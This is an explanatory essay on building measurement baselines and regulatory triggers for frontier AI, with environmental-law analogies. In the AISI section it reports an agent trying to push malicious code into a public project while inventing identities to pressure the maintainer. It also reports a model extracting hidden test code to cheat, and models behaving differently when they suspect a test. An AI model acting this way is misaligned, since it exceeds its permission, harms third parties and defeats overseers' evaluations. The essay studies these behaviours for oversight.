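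To choose between these explanations, a regulator would need to know how much work the agents did, what access they had and how much of their activity anyone checked. None of the three states' laws specifically requires a developer to report these figures. The developer may not have them either, or may have counted them differently each year. A count made in 2028 could still serve as a baseline for 2029, but it would not show whether 2027 had been safer than 2028.

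## Building baselines for frontier AI

Some of the figures that incident reports leave out already exist. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automatic monitor blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. If Anthropic publishes the same figures for August 2027, counted in the same way, anyone can calculate whether the rate has changed.

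Past baselines are much easier to recover for AI than for groundwater, because a developer that keeps a 2026 model can test it again in 2030. Training logs, agents' transcripts and staff messages also survive unless the company deletes them. A regulator that starts late can therefore often still get an earlier baseline, and the cheapest first step is to require companies to keep their records.

### Candidate quantities

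Training compute is the easiest quantity to measure, because the developer's logs record it. Outsiders can estimate it. Suppose a company trained a model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26

If the true speed was between 30 and 50 per cent of the maximum, the estimate is between 2.6 and 4.3 × 10^26 operations. That is precise enough to show that the model exceeds California's threshold, but not to detect a 20 per cent increase from one model to another. A baseline would cover the total computing used for each model, including fine-tuning and abandoned runs, and the number of chips the company holds. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends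 that companies report hardware stockpiles as well as capabilities and incidents.

How a company divides its compute also matters, since the same chips can train a model, serve customers or run research agents. Anthropic examined one week in July 2026 and estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its compute for AI research and development. It considers this estimate conservative and says some safety research needs people more than chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A single week is a weak baseline because one large project could change the figure a lot.

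A capability baseline is a set of dated test scores for a named version of a model, recorded with the tools and instructions the model had. Developers can produce one for each of their models, and outsiders can do so for any model they can access. Older models can still be tested if the developer has kept their weights.

AI's share of AI research is harder to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) suggests several measures and who could track them. Outsiders can estimate the number of researchers and the distribution of compute from public sources. Companies can record how researchers spend their time and what AI systems have permission to do. Governments could collect confidential reports on, for example, how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions and what share of research spending goes to computing and other capital instead of staff. The capital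 share should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it also rises when a company trains a bigger model, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading several measures together.

Only the developer can measure its internal deployment of AI agents. The baseline would include the number of agents, the actions they take, the systems they can reach and the share of their activity that anyone monitors. A company like Anthropic can no longer get a baseline from before large-scale use unless it can reconstruct one from logs, but the August figures are a reasonable late baseline.

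Unauthorised actions can be counted in tests or in real use, where the number blocked depends on how good the monitor is. Suppose a monitor blocks 20 actions per million one year and 30 the next, with no false alarms. If staff secretly plant forbidden actions and find that the monitor caught 50 per cent of them in the first year and 90 per cent in the second, the estimated true rate fell from 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 per million to 30 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 33 per million. This suggests the agents behaved slightly better, even though the monitor blocked more actions.

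Regulators care most about actual harm, but it's hard to attribute to AI. Victims, insurers, online platforms and national cyber agencies each know about some cyberattacks. A baseline would count attacks by type and record how people discovered them. It's too late to build a baseline unaffected by AI, because attackers can already use capable models. Analysts could still compare attacks that AI probably makes easier, such as fraudulent emails, with those it hardly affects, such as laptop theft.

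| Quantity | Who can measure it | Is it too late for a clean baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers exactly, outsiders roughly | No, if logs survive |
| Capability | Developers, and testers with access | No, for models whose weights survive |
| AI's share of research | Developers, and outsiders who can read their records | Partly; old messages and documents allow some reconstruction |
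| Internal deployment | Developers | Yes where agents are already common, unless logs go back far enough |
| Unauthorised actions | Developers in real use, institutes in tests | No for tests of saved models; in real use it depends on old transcripts |
| Cyber harm | Victims, platforms, insurers and cyber agencies | Yes, though older records may help |

### Governments as measurers

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should do much of this measuring themselves. At the time, officials mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which was slow and irregular. If governments ran the measurements, the results would fit policymakers' questions, officials would gain technical skills, and the same tools could serve several purposes. Outside researchers could do part of the work, as long as governments set the objectives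 and kept the core datasets.

Face recognition provided a precedent. The 2018 Gender Shades project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The next year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and also found large disparities. Both were occasional audits, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously.

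They predicted that if governments didn't act, information asymmetries would widen and companies would pay for measurement that suited their commercial interests. Something like this has happened. Anthropic, where Clark worked, designed and published the most detailed public figures on AI's role in AI research, so it chose what to count. The figures may well be accurate, and the company has encouraged its competitors to publish similar ones.

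The 2021 proposal was too modest in one respect, because a government that followed it would learn nothing about a model that a company uses only internally. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to test what any customer could buy and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' intellectual property.

The August 2026 *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, explains that developers let AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so that it can find out the most a model can do. AISI tests models in "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge over many steps.

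Government testers make mistakes too. AISI gave agents open access to the internet and admits it was slow to reconsider this as models improved. Some of its instructions were also faulty. It plans an independent review by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. A regulator that takes its own measurements should expect someone else to repeat some of them, just as it would for a factory's measurements.

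### Definitions before numbers

METR's best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In June 2026, METR tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates (METR, 2026).

The problem was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

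| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counted as success | Over 270 | Beyond the range METR trusts |

Suppose a later model has a time horizon of 30 hours when cheating counts as failure. That is almost triple the earlier model's 11.3 hours, which was scored the same way. A regulator with only the 71-hour figure on file would wrongly conclude that the time horizon had fallen by more than half.

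METR's standard rule makes sense if the question is whether a model can do ordinary software work. Someone worried about cyberattacks might be more interested in the cheating, because extracting hidden code is a useful skill for an attacker. A baseline should therefore include the score under each rule, along with the transcripts so that others can apply a different rule later. METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

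Measures of AI-written code are similarly hard to compare. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates 50 per cent of new code at Google. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code the company merged in May 2026 at over 80 per cent. Merged code has entered the company's shared codebase, while "new code" could also include drafts that nobody used. Suppose AI drafts 900 lines and staff write 100, and reviewers accept 300 of the AI's lines and all of the staff's. AI then wrote 90 per cent of the drafts but 75 per cent of the merged code. To make their figures comparable, the companies would have to count the same kind of code and agree on whether a line still counts as AI-written after a person edits it. Until they do, nobody can conclude from these figures that Anthropic is further along than Google.

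Neither figure measures productivity. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, so a larger share of AI-written code may just mean more code waiting for review.

Anthropic's newer index is meant to cover research as a whole. It uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, and no area had reached AL5.

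Anthropic's own models made these ratings from internal messages and documents. The company acknowledges that letting AI evaluate AI's work is a risk and that the industry has no standard method. If the same model rated both months under the same instructions, the low February figure is some reassurance, because a rater that often mistook AL3 for AL4 would have put more than 1 per cent of that month's work at AL4. But February may have had few borderline cases. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was rated AL3 or AL4, and 26 per cent was rated AL4, so at least 64 per cent was rated AL3. If a tenth of that AL3 work was really AL4, the true AL4 share would be about 32 per cent. Independent people could check for such errors by rating a random sample of tasks from both months without knowing which month each came from.

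The answer also depends on how much weight each task gets. Epoch AI, a research institute, has listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Suppose coding accounts for ten of sixty tasks but half of all working hours. If AI leads all the coding and nothing else, its share is 17 per cent when measured by tasks and 50 per cent when measured by hours.

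Reliable data on risk is hard to get by surveying staff. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and thought its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

The newest outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR had a high level of access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. The redactions may be justified, but they prevent outsiders from using the evidence as a baseline.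 If METR or a regulator stored the full version under seal, a later assessor with the same access could still compare it with new evidence.

### The AISI runs as a baseline

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so a regulator that counted only harm would have recorded none of these actions.

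Calculating a rate requires deciding what to count. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 runs, and most of them belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. This behavior could be counted as 19 actions, 10 affected runs, or a handful of connected episodes. Affected runs are the best unit for comparison because a persistent agent can take many actions in pursuit of one plan.

The rate is 10 ÷ 122 = 8.2 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent (by Wilson's method, which suits small counts).

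Suppose AISI wants to know whether a later model has halved the rate, from 8.2 to 4.1 per cent. The number of runs needed in each round is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Each run either contains an unsanctioned action or doesn't, and p(1 − p) is the variance of such an outcome. The square bracket divided by n is therefore the variance of the difference between the two measured rates, and its square root is the standard error. For a difference to count as significant at the 5 per cent level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Chance will push the measured difference above or below the true one, so a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time. Adding 0.84 raises that to 80 per cent, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. With the AISI figures,

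n = 7.84 × (0.0752 + 0.0393) ÷ 0.04098² ≈ 535

AISI had 122 runs. With two rounds of that size, it would detect a genuine halving only about 27 per cent of the time.

A bigger second round would not help much. Even with unlimited later runs, the uncertainty from the first 122 would keep the chance of detecting a halving below 40 per cent. To get a better baseline, AISI would have to run the old models again, which is possible only if it still has access to them.

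The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and these were not. One agent left public messages and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. If runs can influence each other within batches of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between runs in the same batch, the required number must be multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, which gives about 1,020 runs per round. Removing what agents leave behind after each run would cost much less than doing the extra runs.

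The 8.2 per cent also pools very different models. By subtraction, nine of the ten affected runs were Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

If AISI repeated the exercise with 20 runs of Mythos 5 instead of 43 and gave the other 23 to the five other models, the expected pooled rate would nearly halve, to about 4.3 per cent, even if no model behaved differently. A separate baseline for each model avoids this. It can also need fewer runs where the rate is high, because halving a high rate is a larger change. For Mythos 5, with a rate of 20.9 per cent, the formula gives about 186 runs per round.

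The figure also does not describe these models in ordinary use. The tests allowed open internet access, the developers' cyber filters were off, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its permitted scope. Removing safeguards is the right way to find out what a model might do, but the result is a baseline for that set-up only. AISI has since decided to restrict internet access and monitor tests as they run. If the rate falls to 2 per cent next year, the restrictions may explain the whole fall. AISI could find out by testing Mythos 5 under the new rules alongside the new model.

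### Marginal risk and a trial with 153 novices

A dangerous answer from an AI model adds little risk if anyone can find the same answer in a library. Developers and policymakers therefore often ask about marginal risk, the extra risk that a model creates beyond what people could already do without it. This requires a counterfactual baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

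Comparing the risk with and without a model is sound, because otherwise a regulator would blame AI for every harm in which someone happened to use it. The difficulty is choosing the baseline, which could be the internet without any AI or the internet plus every model already available. If each developer compares its new model only with the best existing one, the result is another shifting baseline, and each increase in risk may look small. A small increase may still matter when many people try. If a model raises the chance of success from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, a million attempts would produce 100 extra successes.

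Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured such a counterfactual in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but not AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on laboratory tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

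Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, but the interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters or making it more than twice as likely.

The trial was too small because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Its designers had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the control group would succeed, but only 6.6 per cent did. At that rate, detecting a doubling to 13.2 per cent would require about 318 people per group.

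Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In growing cells, the easiest core task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the control group, a gap just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

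The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. These findings may not hold for models released a year later, which may make fewer mistakes, or for people with more practice using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The results also don't show that the few who succeeded could have done so on their own, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and left out some of the harder steps.

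A repeat with newer models could use the same tasks and scoring, but would need a new control group because websites and students' habits change. Researchers would also have to decide what that group may use, including whether to block search summaries again, because using the internet without AI is becoming rare. One option is to have two control groups, one with no AI and one with the models of mid-2025.

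### Keeping a baseline usable

Stanford HAI (2026), the university institute behind the yearly AI Index, finds that AI tests meant to stay difficult for years become saturated within months. Once several models score close to 100 per cent, a test can't show which is better. CORE-Bench, for example, asks a model to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. According to *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later.

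The remedy is to introduce a harder test before scores on the old one approach the maximum, and to give both tests to at least one model. Suppose model A scores 60 per cent on the old test and model B scores 95 per cent. On the new test, B scores 40 per cent and model C scores 70 per cent. Percentages from different tests can't simply be added, but the odds of success (successes divided by failures) can be used to link the results.

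- From A to B, on the old test, the odds rise from 1.5 to 19, or 12.7 times.
- From B to C, on the new test, they rise from 0.67 to 2.33, or 3.5 times.

The odds therefore rise about 44-fold from A to C. On the old test, C would have odds of 1.5 × 44 ≈ 66, or a score of about 98.5 per cent, hardly different from B's 95. The calculation assumes that both tests measure the same ability and that a given improvement multiplies the odds by the same factor on each. Giving both tests to three or four models would help check these assumptions.

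Models can also score well because the answers were in their training data. To detect this, testers can keep some tasks unpublished. If a model scores 90 per cent on public tasks and 70 per cent on equally hard unpublished ones, memorised answers may account for much of the gap. Testers should still replace the unpublished tasks from time to time, since a developer that runs a test on its own computers may keep a copy of the questions.

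Models that behave differently when tested are harder to deal with. METR observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment, and AISI cannot say with confidence when its agents knew they were acting in the real world. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8 per cent of the situations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a quarter of tests, the measured rate is 6 per cent. If a later version recognises three quarters, the measured rate falls to 2 per cent, even though the model is no safer in use.

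For this reason, METR would be more worried if future models showed far fewer faults without a good explanation. Held-out tasks don't solve this, because a model can recognise a test it has never seen. Testers can make tests more like ordinary work and read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. They can also compare the results with monitoring records from internal use, where most tasks are real. METR considers it impossible to rule out such evasion with ordinary tests before release, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

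A developer may also change a system between two measurements without changing its name, for instance by rewriting its instructions or adding tools. METR thinks that the prompts in its testing software and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Each baseline entry should therefore identify the exact version of the model and the full setup in which it was tested, including its instructions, tools, prompts and task wording.

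Keeping old models helps with all these problems. A regulator can give an old model the new test, or run it under new conditions, and see how much of an apparent change comes from the measurement. These comparisons are imperfect because old models may depend on software and websites that have since changed. Stored weights also need protection from theft. But keeping a copy costs very little compared with training the model, and many comparisons are impossible without one.

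### A model baseline report

A regulator with the power to demand data could ask every large developer for the following report each year, describing the company on a fixed date. Most of it could stay confidential. A regulator with few staff could begin with items 1, 5, 6 and 9, which are mostly counts and copies.

1. Models. List every model in use or in training, including those used only internally, with an exact version number and the date on which internal use began.
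2. Compute. For each model, give the total number of training operations, including fine-tuning. State how many chips the company controls and how it divided their use over the past three months between training, research, safety work and customers.
3. Capability. Give scores on tests that the regulator names, under each scoring rule it names. Attach the tools, instructions and time limits, and the results of at least one older model on the same tests.
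4. AI's share of research. Rate a random sample of tasks on a published scale. Report the result by number of tasks and by hours, and have people outside the company rate part of the sample again.
5. Internal deployment. For each month of the past year, give the average number of agents running, the number of actions they took, the systems they could reach or change, and the share of actions that a monitor or a person checked.
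6. Unauthorised actions. Count every action outside an agent's written permission, along with the number of separate runs or sessions affected. Keep tests apart from real use and report each model separately. Include the share of planted violations that the monitors caught.
7. Outside effects. List every person or organisation that an unauthorised action reached, whether or not it caused harm, with the dates of the event, its discovery and the warning to those affected.
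8. Counterfactuals. For any claim that a model adds little risk, state what the comparison assumes people could use without it, when the study took place and which models it tested.
9. Retained material. Confirm that the company has kept the weights, testing software, transcripts and logs behind these figures, and for how long it will keep them.
10. Method and error. Give the definition, the sample size and a 95 per cent interval for each estimate. Say who made the measurement and who paid for it.
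11. Changes. List every change of definition or method since the last report, and give the affected figures under both the old method and the new one. Keep the earlier figures on file.

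## Deciding when data should trigger action, and what to do without them

A regulator may receive accurate reports every year and still do nothing about them, because no law requires action when the results are bad. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which the US Congress passed in 1969, has this weakness.

### Predictions that nobody checks

Under NEPA, a federal agency whose project would have significant effects must write an environmental impact statement that predicts them and sets out the alternatives. The Supreme Court has held that the Act imposes only procedural duties, so NEPA does not stop the agency from then choosing the most damaging alternative. Critics say that agencies often leave the analysis to consultants far removed from the decision-makers, and finish it after they have effectively decided.

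Karkkainen thinks these critics overlook the changes agencies make to avoid a full statement. Often an agency promises measures to keep the damage below the "significant" level and then writes only a short assessment.

The Act does not require anyone to check whether the promised measures worked. Suppose a road will destroy 14 acres of wetland, and officials treat a net loss of 10 acres as significant. The agency promises to create 6 new acres, predicts a net loss of 8, and writes the short assessment. If only 3 of the new acres survive, the net loss is 11 and the road should have had a full statement, but nobody learns this without a follow-up count.

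Karkkainen's *Toward a smarter NEPA* (2002) proposes requiring monitoring after a project starts, and adjusting the protective measures if the prediction turns out wrong. In the example, the agency would count the new acres after one, three and five years, and create more if too few had survived. Agencies could also shorten their environmental impact statements, which they now pad to survive lawsuits over predictions that are bound to be inexact.

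This is a good remedy for damage that can be repaired, but it would come too late for a species that had died out. It also relies on agencies to find their own mistakes, which they may prefer not to do. In 2023 Congress took a different approach and generally limited statements to two years and 150 pages. That should save time, but if a statement takes less work, agencies also have less reason to redesign a project to avoid one.

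Alyson Flournoy, a law professor, would go further than Karkkainen. As Kysar and Salzman describe it, her proposed National Environmental Legacy Act would require society to define what it wants to leave to later generations, monitor whether it is on course, and forbid actions inconsistent with that goal.

### Permits that depend on data

A trigger is a value or event, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to act. *Adjudicatory Triggers of Enhanced Ambient Environment Information* (Buzbee 2008) examines laws in which the trigger is a permit application. The applicant and opponents want to influence the decision, and officials fear a lawsuit whether they grant or deny the permit, so all of them have reasons to collect data that nobody had collected before.

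His main example is Westway, a highway, park and property development that New York planned in the 1970s along 4.2 miles of Manhattan's west side. Much of it was to be built on new land in the Hudson River. The first impact statement called the water between the old piers biologically impoverished, which seemed plausible because the river was full of sewage and debris. But the state needed a permit to fill in the river, and its consultants had to sample the fish. Their technical files showed that young striped bass, a species in trouble along the East Coast, used the area heavily. The drafters had averaged fish counts from the crowded water near the piers with those from the emptier middle of the river. A federal judge found that one of their graphs showed only about a third of the bass actually there, and after trials in 1981 and 1982 he cancelled the permits.

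For the next attempt, a panel of fisheries experts recommended a study lasting two winters. Governor Mario Cuomo persuaded the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues these permits, to stop after one. This backfired because the rules at the time required the Corps to assume the worst where information was uncertain. There was also a legal presumption against filling in a river, so the state had to prove that the project would do little harm. The judge rejected the second permit in 1985, and the state gave up the project in exchange for almost $2 billion to spend on public transport and a smaller road.

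Normally an agency that wants to restrict something suffers from missing data. Here the applicant did, which is why the data mattered so much.

Buzbee contrasts this with a part of the Clean Water Act that told states to identify their polluted waters and calculate how much pollution each could bear. No company needed the answer to get a permit, and states did not take seriously the threat that the federal government would do the work for them. States left most of the work undone for over a decade, until citizens sued.

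The Clean Air Act combines a permit with a threshold. Where air pollution exceeds a federal limit, a company that wants to build a plant must arrange for existing sources to cut their emissions and must match the best pollution control achieved at any similar plant. The company cannot get a permit if it is breaking the rules at its other sites or if the state is failing to carry out its own clean-air plan, so someone has to check both whenever a company applies.

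Most permit laws have no such check, and Buzbee sees other faults in them. They produce data only where somebody wants to build, and nobody has to combine one study with the next. They also depend on opponents who can afford an expert, as Westway's opponents could. Most applications attract few challenges, and the Corps reported refusing only about 1 per cent of applications to fill waters and wetlands. That figure does not prove the Corps is lax, since applicants may drop or change their worst plans before the Corps decides. Buzbee suggests a searchable archive of past studies, checks on old predictions, and public money for citizens whose involvement proves useful.

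### Setting a threshold

Whoever drafts a threshold has to choose its level, how sure the regulator must be that a site has exceeded it, who decides, and who may waive the response. Setting the level too low causes false alarms, while setting it too high means the regulator misses real harm.

Suppose a state monitors 1,000 household wells near gas drilling. Gas has leaked into 20 of them and raised their methane by 6 milligrams per litre. Methane in the other 980 has not changed. Measurement error scatters the recorded changes around the true ones with a standard deviation of 2 milligrams per litre. The state spends $10,000 investigating each well whose recorded rise exceeds the trigger.

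With the trigger at 4, an unchanged well causes a false alarm when its reading is at least two standard deviations too high. This happens about 2.3 per cent of the time, so the state can expect 980 × 0.023 ≈ 22 false alarms. The state misses a leak when a leaking well's reading is at least one standard deviation too low. This happens about 16 per cent of the time, or in 3.2 of the 20 leaking wells on average. The last two columns of the table add the cost of the false alarms to the harm from missed leaks.

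| Trigger (rise in mg per litre) | False alarms | Missed leaks | Total cost if a missed leak does $200,000 of harm | Total cost if it does $500,000 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65 | 1.3 | $0.92 million | $1.32 million |
| 4 | 22 | 3.2 | $0.86 million | $1.81 million |
| 5 | 6 | 6.2 | $1.30 million | $3.15 million |

Of these three levels, 4 is the cheapest if a missed leak does $200,000 of harm, and 3 is the cheapest if it does $500,000. People who agree on every measurement can therefore still disagree about the trigger if they disagree about how much harm a missed leak does.

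Better data reduce both false alarms and missed leaks. If the state took four independent samples from each well before drilling and four afterwards, the standard deviation would fall from 2 to 1. A trigger of 3 would then cause about one false alarm and miss almost no leaks.

The required confidence can matter more than the trigger level. Suppose the law requires the state to be 95 per cent confident that the true rise exceeds 4. A single recorded rise must then reach 4 + 1.645 × 2 ≈ 7.3, and the state misses about 74 per cent of the leaks. In Parker County, EPA and the Texas regulator disagreed mainly about the standard of proof.

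How confident a regulator should be before acting depends on the action. Taking another sample costs little, so a recorded rise of 3 could be enough to justify it. An order to stop drilling is much more expensive and should require stronger evidence. A drafter can write both steps into one rule.

Westway also shows why it matters who decides. The federal government reassigned the EPA regional director who had opposed the highway, and the state fired the environmental commissioner who had refused it an air permit. Their successors let the project pass its air review after small design changes, such as fences and bushes to keep people away from the fumes at the tunnel mouths. Later, the Corps engineer responsible for the river permit turned out to have been negotiating for a job with the applicant's main engineering consultant.

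An automatic response leaves less room for such pressure. But it would stop work whenever a laboratory made a mistake, so an official needs the power to waive it. The rule can name that official, require them to publish their reasons, and end each waiver after, say, 90 days unless they renew it. An AI regulator would face the same choices if its trigger were the share of test runs with unauthorised actions.

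### Filling a gap or bridging it

Sometimes the data needed to set a sensible threshold will not exist for years. *Strategies for Closing the Chemical Data Gap* (Applegate and Baer, 2006) distinguishes two responses. A regulator can fill the gap by getting somebody to produce the missing data, or bridge it by adopting rules that need less data.

Their best-known example of a bridge is the technology standard, which requires factories to control pollution as much as the best available equipment allows. The regulator needs to know that a substance is dangerous, but not exactly how dangerous it is at each dose. EPA originally had to set limits for hazardous air pollutants according to their health effects, and the programme stalled. In 1990 Congress switched it to technology standards, and it began to make progress. As late as 2006, EPA's main toxicity database had no assessment for more than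 a fifth of these pollutants, so health-based limits might still have been delayed.

A legislature can also list chemicals itself, or give an industry a few years to phase one out. California's Proposition 65 also allows action while data are lacking, since the state only has to identify a chemical as a hazard for the duty to warn to apply.

Applegate and Baer, writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, argue for bridging data gaps because filling them is slow and expensive. Filling them may also never end, since there is always more to learn about a chemical and a manufacturer can always commission another study. They add that the extra precision may be worth less than it costs.

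Suppose a filter costs a factory $5 million a year and would prevent all the harm from a chemical. The chemical may do $20 million of harm a year, or none. If the chance that it is harmful is 30 per cent, the expected harm without the filter is 0.3 × 20 = $6 million a year, more than the filter costs, so it makes sense to install the filter now and test the chemical in the meantime. Below 25 per cent, it is better to test first. This assumes that the factory can remove the filter later and save the money. If the money went on equipment that nobody could resell, the case for testing first would be stronger.

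Bridging has drawbacks. A technology standard may make a factory spend money controlling a nearly harmless substance, or let it release too much of a very toxic one. Officials still need detailed engineering knowledge of each industry. Once the equipment is in place, nobody has much reason to find out how toxic the chemical is.

Shifting the burden of proof to the company, as licensing and penalty defaults do, avoids this last problem. Applegate and Baer consider it the most effective single step because it lets regulators act without complete data and also helps to produce the missing data.

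### The Puget Sound rockfish

In 2010 the National Marine Fisheries Service put yelloweye rockfish, canary rockfish and bocaccio in Puget Sound, Washington State, under the protection of the Endangered Species Act. Rockfish there had declined for more than 50 years, partly because of fishing. There was little information about these three rockfish species, so the agency relied on data from other rockfish, according to *ESA-listed Puget Sound rockfish*.

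The Act allows the agency to protect a local population only if it is distinct from the rest of its species. Hardly anyone had studied the genetics of the three species in the Sound. Other rockfish there differed clearly from those on the outer coast, as the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound explains, so it was reasonable to guess that these three would too.

After the listing, biologists set out to test the guess. The fish were rare, so the biologists asked recreational anglers where they had caught them. They then caught some of each species, clipped a small piece of fin for genetic analysis, and let the fish go.

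The guess was right for yelloweye, which differed genetically from the coastal fish. The distinct population also extended further than the agency had assumed, so the agency enlarged the protected area. Canary rockfish in the Sound did not differ genetically from those on the coast. In 2017 the agency took them off the list, the first time it had done so for any marine fish, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Science Leading to Recovery and Delisting of Puget Sound Rockfish*. Bocaccio stayed on the list. Kelly, Levin and Lee (2017), in *Science, Policy, and Data-Driven Decisions in a Data Vacuum*, conclude that the later evidence suggested a different outcome for each of the three species. They add that a decision made with almost no evidence plainly exposes the defaults and preferences of the people who make it.

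The canary rockfish listing was a false alarm only in that the agency had wrongly treated the local fish as a separate population. The research did not show that they were plentiful. Courthouse News reported that rules against fishing deeper than 120 feet would probably stay in place after the delisting, and that the agency planned to rely on general rockfish surveys rather than the special monitoring that follows a species' recovery. If those surveys catch few canary rockfish, a later decline may be hard to detect.

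On the whole, the decision to protect first and study afterwards looks defensible. The agency corrected its mistake about canary rockfish within seven years, while a population of slow-growing fish might have taken decades to recover from being wrongly left unprotected. The listing also seems to have prompted much of the research, although that research might have happened anyway. It helped that a laboratory could answer the open question with a piece of fin.

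### Whether AI rules should wait for evidence

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. He said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

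People who want to delay costly rules have a serious argument. Regulators have no past AI catastrophes to count, whereas they can count leaking wells. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of such risks are therefore not meaningful, because they cannot be calibrated. Without a credible probability, no one can weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of missing a real danger, and a frightening enough story could justify almost any restriction. The drawbacks of a strict rule are more certain. It may slow useful research, favour large companies that can afford lawyers, target the wrong danger, and be hard to repeal.

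*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, reserves its high standard of evidence for what it calls highly committal policy, so it does not require proof before every rule.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence favours inaction, because the available evidence is a biased sample. Developers choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many depend on money from the companies that regulation would affect.

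They also argue that a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Even the 24 earlier flights by all shuttles are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 12 per cent, because at that rate there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of 24 successes in a row (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05).

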